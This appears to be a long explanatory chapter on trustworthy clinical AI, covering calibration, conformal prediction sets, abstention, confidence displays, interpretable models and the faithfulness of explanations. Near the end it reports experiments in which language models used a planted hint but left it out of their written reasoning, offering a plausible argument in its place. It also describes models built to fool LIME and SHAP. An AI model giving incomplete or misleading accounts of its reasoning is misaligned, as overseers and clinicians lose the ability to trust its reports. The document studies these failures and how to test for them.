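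*VOLTA* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that research since 2017 has found some newer image-recognition designs to be both highly accurate and well calibrated. It also cites one study which found that models corrected by Platt or temperature scaling were less well calibrated than their developers had reported. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of one small model's stated confidence from 0.257 to 0.150, but that of a much larger model only from 0.210 to 0.194. A hospital should therefore check the corrected probabilities on cases that were not used to make the correction.

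### Conformal prediction

When several diagnoses are possible, a system can show a list of plausible ones instead of a single diagnosis with a probability. Conformal prediction is a way of building the list so that it includes the true diagnosis at a chosen rate. It works with any underlying model. With 99 past cases and a target of at most 10% errors, the steps are as follows:

1. Set aside 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
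2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

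If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the list includes every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For a breathless patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 15% for chronic lung disease, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. If the model gave pneumonia 92%, the list would contain only pneumonia.

The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that the only assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. This assumption may not hold for a patient from a different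 hospital.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the method to cancer images. For one breast cancer patient, the list contained three subtypes that differed in their status for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drug. This showed the doctor that the patient needed another test before treatment. Across four tasks, the list included the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top choice was wrong. This figure is hard to interpret without the length of the lists, since a list of every possible label would always include the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with labels from several experts and found that the lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

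### What the 90% leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it doesn't show whether the list is less reliable for some groups. Suppose the list includes the true diagnosis for 95% of 800 patients and 70% of another 200. That is 760 plus 140, or 900 of 1,000, which is exactly the guaranteed 90%. If the 200 are the patients taking steroids, the list omits the true diagnosis for 60 of them.

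For sepsis, the average can be even more misleading, since the model that never raises an alert would meet a 90% target. Calibrating separately for each group that matters, here patients with and without sepsis, fixes this. *Conformal Risk Prediction* describes earlier work on skin images in which calibrating by group maintained the target rate across demographic groups. Each group needs its own calibration cases, so the hospital needs records from about 990 patients to collect 99 with sepsis.

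The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have drawn. With any one set, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 95%. With 999 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small, because the guarantee is usually stated as holding for sets of any size.

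Rare, severe errors are the hardest to rule out. Even if a system made no errors, a supplier would need to test it on about 300 severe cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate in such cases was below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested claims about severe errors in three kinds of medical imaging. The evidence supported an overall limit of 5% in two of them and a limit of 1% in none, because there were too few severe cases. A supplier that promises a 1% limit should have to say how many severe cases it tested.

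### Declining to predict

Under the safe-fail strategy from engineering, a model can abstain and refer the patient to a person, usually when its confidence falls below a threshold.

Abstention can make a model look better without helping any patient. Of the 40 septic patients the alert misses, 30 take steroids. Suppose a new version declines to score those 30, along with 120 patients without sepsis whom it would not have flagged. It still catches 60 cases, but it now scores only 70 septic patients, so the supplier can advertise a sensitivity of 86% instead of 60%, even though ward staff still have to find the other 30. The supplier should report how many patients the model refers to staff and how many of them have sepsis, and the hospital should check that its staff do better on those patients than the model would have done.

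Low confidence also fails to flag some unreliable predictions, because a model can be confident about a patient unlike any in its training data. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one answer to the other, and in many models confidence rises with distance from that boundary. For example, a simple model trained on adults might estimate the risk of sepsis from pulse alone, with a logit of $0.1 \times (\text{pulse} - 110)$. At 110 beats a minute, it gives a risk of 50%. A healthy newborn can have a pulse of 150, for which the model gives a risk of 98%. The newborn is far from the boundary but also far from every patient in the training data, so the data provide no evidence for that estimate.

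Recalibrating on adults doesn't fix this. A temperature of 2 would lower the newborn's predicted risk only to 88%, and a conformal list with the threshold above would contain only "sepsis". The system needs a separate check on whether the patient resembles the training cases, such as the distance to the most similar ones or a limit on age. It should abstain if a patient fails either check, however confident the prediction is.

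Even well-chosen abstentions affect what people do. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The researchers picked 28 predictions on which the model was only 10% accurate, and showed some clinicians these predictions and others the message "the model defers to you".

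| On the conditions the model got wrong | Diagnoses correct | False positives | Missed diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Prediction withheld | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians missed more conditions than they did with no AI. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by 35%, a statistically significant increase. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had passed a check on what the message meant. For sepsis, where a missed case is the greater danger, "no score" should probably come with an instruction to examine the patient. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong when they chose which to withhold, so a real system would withhold predictions less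 accurately.

### What people do with a confidence figure

In an early experiment, people used an AI system's stated confidence sensibly but did not necessarily make better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, received information from the AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some were told how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

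Participants who saw the AI's confidence in each case switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see it switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. Showing confidence therefore made trust better calibrated, but it did not improve final accuracy. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so when the AI's confidence was low, participants had good reason to doubt its answer but no better answer of their own.

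A nurse might have an advantage over the model, since a nurse can see that a patient is confused or has mottled skin and the model can't. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants a similar advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling them so, but it made no significant difference to how much they trusted the AI. In the similar income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, confidence figures did raise accuracy, perhaps because those participants were nearly as accurate as the AI to begin with. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang (2026) discusses what appears to be the same experiment and adds that participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system better.

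Other results are also mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy, so they must have rejected good advice along with bad. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed scans faster and reported more trust when they saw where the model was uncertain, but neither result shows that they caught more of its errors.

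Some researchers deliberately adjust the displayed probability to suit the reader. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) started with a calibrated model and adjusted its output using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, and people's decisions improved. However, the adjusted number may no longer match how often the predicted outcome occurs. A hospital that did this would be replacing a figure staff can check with one meant to influence their decisions, and it should at least tell them.

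### Prediction sets in front of clinicians

Lists of possible diagnoses have helped in some trials. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate when they received conformal sets. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), 62 cardiologists received either one suggested reading of a heart trace or a set of possible readings, from an AI system simulated by the researchers. The set improved accuracy, especially in complex cases (by about half a standard deviation) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (by two-thirds of a standard deviation).

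A larger experiment on sepsis suggests the opposite. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have, if they had always followed the advice |
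|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No display differed significantly from no AI, and the advantage of one recommendation over several options could be due to chance. The clearest result was that physicians shown one poor recommendation often moved to a similar but better treatment, while those shown several options tended to pick one from the list whether the advice was good or poor. One participant complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

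These lists held the treatments with the lowest predicted risk of death. They were not conformal sets, so they weren't guaranteed to include the best treatment. They were also meant to help clinicians choose a treatment, whereas the cardiologists had to identify what they saw. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but together they show that we can't assume a longer list will make clinicians think harder.

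*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) identifies the more basic problem that theory doesn't determine how a person should best use a prediction set. The doctor can compare a calibrated probability of 33% with their threshold of 40%, but a set containing both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" doesn't allow that comparison because it would look the same at 25% and at 75%. For a yes-or-no alert, a calibrated probability is more useful. Sets are better suited to cases with many possible diagnoses, where they can remind a doctor of one that is easy to overlook.

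### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can state its confidence when asked, but it generates that number as text, so the number need not match how often its answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 scored worse than this guessing baseline. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, so an update may not improve calibration.

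None of those questions was medical, and results in radiology are less encouraging. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, in which a laboratory at Ashoka University in India tested 16 models on 200 cases. A confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, but several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Models built for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

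Small models can be much more overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence of the models tested was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities the models computed internally for their answers, so those probabilities may be a better starting point for developers who can access them. The wording used to ask a model for its confidence also matters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found no single way of asking that worked best everywhere.

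Training can considerably improve how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a report-writing model to state its confidence in each report. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.310 to 0.034, while the reports stayed about as good. Confidence in individual sentences remained harder to calibrate, although a doctor checking a report needs to know which sentences to doubt.

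A hospital that uses a language model for advice should test the model's stated confidence on local cases, with the exact prompt that staff will use, and recalibrate it like any other score. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes, because a new prompt can alter the confidence figures as much as a new model can.

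## Choosing an interpretable model or explaining an opaque one

A calibrated probability helps a doctor decide how much weight to give an alert, but it doesn't show which facts about the patient produced that probability. A hospital that wants its staff to know this can choose an interpretable model, which has a decision rule that a person can read and follow, though it may be less accurate than an opaque one. Or the hospital can keep an opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced by a second method after training. This explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model computed, and a doctor reading it usually can't tell.

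### Models that a person can read

A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. An invented one for sepsis might look like this:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Temperature above 38.3 °C or below 36 °C | 1 |
| 22 or more breaths a minute | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure of 100 or less | 1 |
| New confusion | 2 |

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
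| Risk of sepsis | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A nurse adds 1 point for a patient's fever and 2 for new confusion, and finds that a total of 3 corresponds to a risk of 27%. The nurse can also see what the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes steroids.

Doctors have written scores like this by hand for decades, but an algorithm can now choose the findings and the points from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one called RiskSLIM. It allows only whole-number points from −10 to 10 and looks for the best balance between fitting past cases and keeping the list short. This is hard to compute, but the obvious alternative, rounding the coefficients of an ordinary statistical model, tends to give less accurate scores. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a score by trial and error.

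A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The user starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida court records, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
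3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, $\lambda$, for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* similarly limited its decision rules for children with torso injuries to fewer than ten steps, so that clinicians could apply them in real time.

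Even a short rule list can mislead a reader about the reasons for a prediction. The list predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, whatever their age. But a man of 30 with four prior offences reaches that rule only after failing the first two, which both mention age, so a reader may think his age contributed to the prediction. *No silver bullet* argues for this reason that readable models need computed explanations too. For a rule list or decision tree, a program can quickly find a set of conditions that is enough to determine the prediction and includes no unnecessary ones.

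A generalized additive model can use more information than a short score or list. It gives each input its own curve, and adds up the values:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the risk, $b$ is a starting value, and $f_1$ might be the curve for pulse. The user reads off that curve how much the patient's pulse adds or subtracts, and does the same for the other inputs. Suppose $b$ is −3, a pulse of 120 adds 1.2, a low blood pressure adds 0.9 and a normal temperature subtracts 0.9. The total is −1.8, which corresponds to a risk of 14%. If the alert goes off at 25%, this patient does not trigger it.

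A doctor can see from the temperature curve that a normal temperature lowers the estimated risk for everyone, even patients on steroids, which can suppress fever. The developer could add a term for the combination of steroids and temperature that cancels the subtraction for these patients. The total would then be −0.9, the risk 29%, and the alert would go off. The invented sepsis alert misses 30 patients on steroids, and with a model of this kind, someone might have found out why before the alert reached the ward.

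The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely tested additive model, includes terms for pairs of inputs and displays each as a coloured map. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) points out that these maps can be too irregular to check against medical knowledge, and proposes a model that restricts each map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, this model was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), additive models are much harder to read when there are several possible diagnoses than when the output is yes or no.

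### How post hoc methods work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around it:

1. Take the patient whose alert needs explaining.
2. Make many altered copies of the record, changing the pulse in one, the temperature and age in another, and so on.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the real patient.
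5. Fit a linear model with few inputs to the opaque model's outputs.
6. Show the largest coefficients as the reasons for the alert.

If $f$ is the opaque model, $g$ the simple one and $\pi_x(x')$ the weight of a copy $x'$, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many inputs. The result depends on how the method makes the copies, some of which may describe patients who could not exist.

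Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the difference between this patient's risk and a baseline. Let $v(S)$ be the risk when the model has only the inputs in the set $S$. Among $n$ inputs in the full set $N$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

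This is the average rise in risk when input $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. The risk is 20% with a fast pulse (A) alone, 16% with low blood pressure (B) alone, and 40% with both.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| B joins first | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
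| Average | 17 | 13 |

The two shares add up to 30 points, the full rise from 10% to 40%. Without the fast pulse, the model's risk estimate would fall by 24 points, from 40% to 16%, rather than the 17 a doctor might expect from seeing "fast pulse: 17 points". The two signs together add 14 points beyond what they add separately, and the method splits this extra amount equally between them, so the display doesn't show that the combination matters. The 17 also describes only the model's estimate, so it doesn't mean that slowing the pulse would lower the patient's real risk.

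A model usually can't run with an input missing, so SHAP, the best-known software for this method, fills the gap with values from other patients. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible subsets, so the general version, KernelSHAP, estimates each input's share of the prediction from a sample of those subsets. TreeSHAP instead uses a shortcut that works for models built from decision trees.

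Saliency maps explain decisions about images. The basic version calculates the gradient of the model's score with respect to each pixel, which is how much a tiny change in the pixel's brightness would alter the score, and colours the most sensitive pixels. Variants multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, average it over noisy copies of the image, or add it up while the image fades in from black (integrated gradients). Grad-CAM uses the network's last image-processing layer and produces a coarser map.

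A counterfactual explanation of a sepsis alert might read, "There would have been no alert if the pulse had been 112 instead of 120." This is easy to understand but reveals nothing about the rest of the model. There may also be several such explanations for the same patient. If a blood pressure 6 mmHg higher might have prevented the alert too, the software's designer has to decide whether that is a larger change than 8 beats per minute.

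### Early failures

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, although the pixels that had counted for and against the label were scrambled almost at once.

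In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps. A radiologist therefore can't judge a map by whether it highlights something sensible, since a method that ignores the model can do that too.

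Different explanation methods also give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreement. They also compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images divided into large regions, but two gradient methods were almost uncorrelated when compared pixel by pixel.

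Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful to the model, because they can measure different things. Take a model that computes $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ for a patient with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first, because a small change in $x_1$ has four times the effect of the same change in $x_2$. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranks $x_2$ first, because $x_2$ contributes 5 to the total and $x_1$ only 2. Both rankings are correct, but a doctor who sees a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell which one it shows. A requirement for an explanation should specify what the explanation must measure.

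A developer can also deliberately design a model so that its explanations mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely on race or sex and designed them so that the explanations hid this. On two of three datasets, LIME gave an irrelevant feature as the main reason in every test case. A hospital should not accept a supplier's explanations as proof of what the model uses.

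### Newer tests and what they found

A simple test of faithfulness is to delete everything the explanation leaves out and see whether the output stays the same. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, applied this test to a model that detects offensive tweets. Keeping only four highlighted words out of about 15 reproduced the original output 98% of the time, compared with 74% for four random words. A supplier could therefore report 74% faithfulness for an uninformative explanation, so any such figure needs a comparison with random highlighting.

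*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Developers have also begun to build the explanation into the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier that produces its own maps, which changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, which is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish that the map is right.

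Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This would spare users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

The most informative recent test uses a model whose workings are already known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. Because the model is additive, they could calculate exactly how much each input mattered across all respondents. They then applied post hoc methods to the same model as if it were opaque.

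| Method | Samples | Agreement with the true ranking (Kendall's τ) | Pairs of inputs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.72 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.87 | 94% |
| LIME | Any number tested | 0.63 | 81% |

The last column is derived from τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. LIME's ten most important inputs included only about six of the true ten, and more samples didn't help. KernelSHAP did fairly well with enough samples, so a hospital that uses it should ask how many samples the software takes for each alert. The test covers average importance over many people, but a nurse sees the explanation of a single alert, which is the kind of case LIME was designed for. The EBM is also much simpler than a large neural network, for which nobody has an exact answer to check explanations against.

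### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and developers could use it instead. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

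An explanation may also match the model's outputs while using different inputs. In US data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a rule based on race could imitate a model that doesn't use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica journalists made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, when they fitted a model that included race to its scores and concluded that the tool itself depended on race. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

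Even a faithful explanation can omit too much. In an example from Rudin, saliency maps for a picture of a dog look essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture affected the model's score for each label, but not how.

Interpretable models also make it easier for people to account for information the model doesn't have. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. On a ward, a nurse who can see that the score leaves out mottled skin can allow for it. Simpler models also reduce data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if staff mistype 1% of them, almost three in four assessments contain an error. The rule list with three conditions was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

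Rudin argues that simple, accurate models exist because a limited dataset usually allows many models to be almost equally accurate. If this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. A particular dataset may still not allow one, and finding a simple, accurate model can take a lot of computing and medical expertise. Companies also have little reason to look, because it is hard to charge for each use of a rule that fits on a card.

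Rudin therefore suggests two rules for regulators. The stricter would ban an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model performs as well, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely be used for high-stakes decisions. But this would be very hard to prove, because nobody can try every possible model. The milder rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which a hospital can already require in a contract.

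### The case for validation, and the replies

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't give doctors useful explanations of individual decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. If a heat map highlights part of a lung on a chest X-ray, the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to the cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or some detail no person would notice, and will tend to assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked at. Ghassemi and colleagues would not require explanations for clinical use, but they think explanations can help developers look for faults.

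Ghassemi and Rudin agree that post hoc explanations are a poor basis for decisions about individual patients. They disagree about what to do instead, and much of that disagreement depends on whether an interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. If one does, the hospital can validate both models, so validation is no reason to prefer the opaque one. If none does, Rudin's rules would permit the opaque model, and the hospital would still need the validation Ghassemi calls for.

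*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues against Rudin that readable models can't adequately describe many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who hold that doctors are obliged to use an opaque model if it gives patients the best results on average. Two reviews partly support Ghassemi's criticism. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes current explanation methods as unstable, inconsistent and insufficiently tested in clinics, and *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* finds all of them somewhat unsatisfactory so far. The second review still says doctors should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake those factors for causes.

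The best argument for explaining opaque models is that explanations help engineers find faults during development. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark. The organisers and entrants had missed this for years, because the test pictures had the same watermark and the classifier's scores were unaffected. Heat maps revealed the problem. An engineer can follow up such a clue with further tests, so an explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful in development, but a nurse treating a patient can't run those tests.

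### Where opaque models are more accurate

Rudin wrote that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful data. This claim was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. *TabArena*, a public leaderboard, compares methods on 51 tabular datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the leaderboard's "improvability" measure as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets, so a lower figure is better.

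| Method | June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (interpretable) | 14% | 21% |
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | 8% | 17% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6% | 15% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | – | 3% |

The first column comes from *TabArena* (2025) and the second from *TabAbax* (2026). The older methods' figures rose because of tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on very many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training, and not because the older methods got worse. According to the ratings in the November leaderboard, another of these models, Kumo-Tabular, should beat the EBM on about 98% of tables, while CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70%.

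If the EBM had an AUC of 0.90 on some task, a 21% lower error would mean an AUC of about 0.92. Whether that difference matters depends on how staff use each model. Suppose an opaque sepsis alert catches 68 of 100 septic patients and a readable one catches 60, with equal numbers of false alerts. Staff act on 90% of correct alerts and find 65% of the missed cases on their own. Then 18 septic patients go unrecognised with the opaque alert and 20 with the readable one. But if staff can see from the readable model that it performs poorly for patients on steroids, and this helps them find more than 70% of the cases it misses, the readable alert becomes the safer choice. Finding out whether it helps that much requires a test with staff.

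The average gap is also a poor guide to a particular task. In the heart-attack study of 442,067 people by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the EBM had an AUC of 0.843, compared with 0.844 for the best of nine other models. Even a simple logistic regression reached 0.841. The EBM scored 88,000 people in a tenth of a second, while the best foundation model took 19 minutes. Removing two inputs that revealed the answer, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, reduced every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The foundation models in this study were older than the ones that now lead *TabArena*, so the result doesn't rule out a gap between the EBM and the newest models.

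A hospital also cannot rely on a general ranking to pick the best interpretable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and then to something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could ask the supplier to fit an EBM to the same records and report results for both models.

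The choice between an interpretable model and an opaque one may become less stark. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) attempts to make foundation models interpretable by tying each prediction to particular past cases, which a doctor could look up. It also describes GAMformer, an earlier system that uses a foundation model to estimate the curves of an additive model in one step.

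Scores and rule lists don't work on images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage here. One way to make them more readable is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. The comparisons are the model's actual calculation, but a person still has to guess why two patches scored as similar. DeepMind's system for eye disease is a compromise, because it has a readable map between two opaque networks.

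No interpretable model comes close to a large language model at answering open questions about a patient from free text. A hospital can sometimes use the language model for a narrower task, such as searching the notes for signs like new confusion and quoting the sentence where it found each one. A scoring system could then calculate the risk from those signs, and staff can check both the quotations and the calculation.

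### Do language models report their real reasons?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a post hoc explanation, this reasoning can affect the answer, because it becomes input for the words that follow. But the model also does a lot of computation that never appears in the text, so the written reasoning may leave out a decisive factor.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should include it. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, the written reasoning included the hint in less than half of the cases where a model had used it, and often gave a plausible argument for the hinted answer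 instead. Other work from 2025 suggests that written reasoning is more revealing when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence about how a model reached its answer, but a doctor can't assume it is complete.

A hospital can run the same test on its own decision-support model. It might take 100 past cases and add a line to each record saying that a colleague suspects pneumonia. If the advice changes to pneumonia in 30 cases and the reasoning mentions the colleague in 12 of them, the influence was disclosed 40% of the time. The hospital can also change a fact that the reasoning relies on. If the reasoning cites a high lactate level as evidence of sepsis, but the advice stays the same when the level is changed to normal, the lactate level was not decisive. One such case proves little, because the other findings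 might have been enough, but a pattern over many cases would show that the stated reasons are a poor guide to what determines the advice.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a network's internal features rather than its written reasoning. These features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes, which is better evidence of the feature's role than a correlation.

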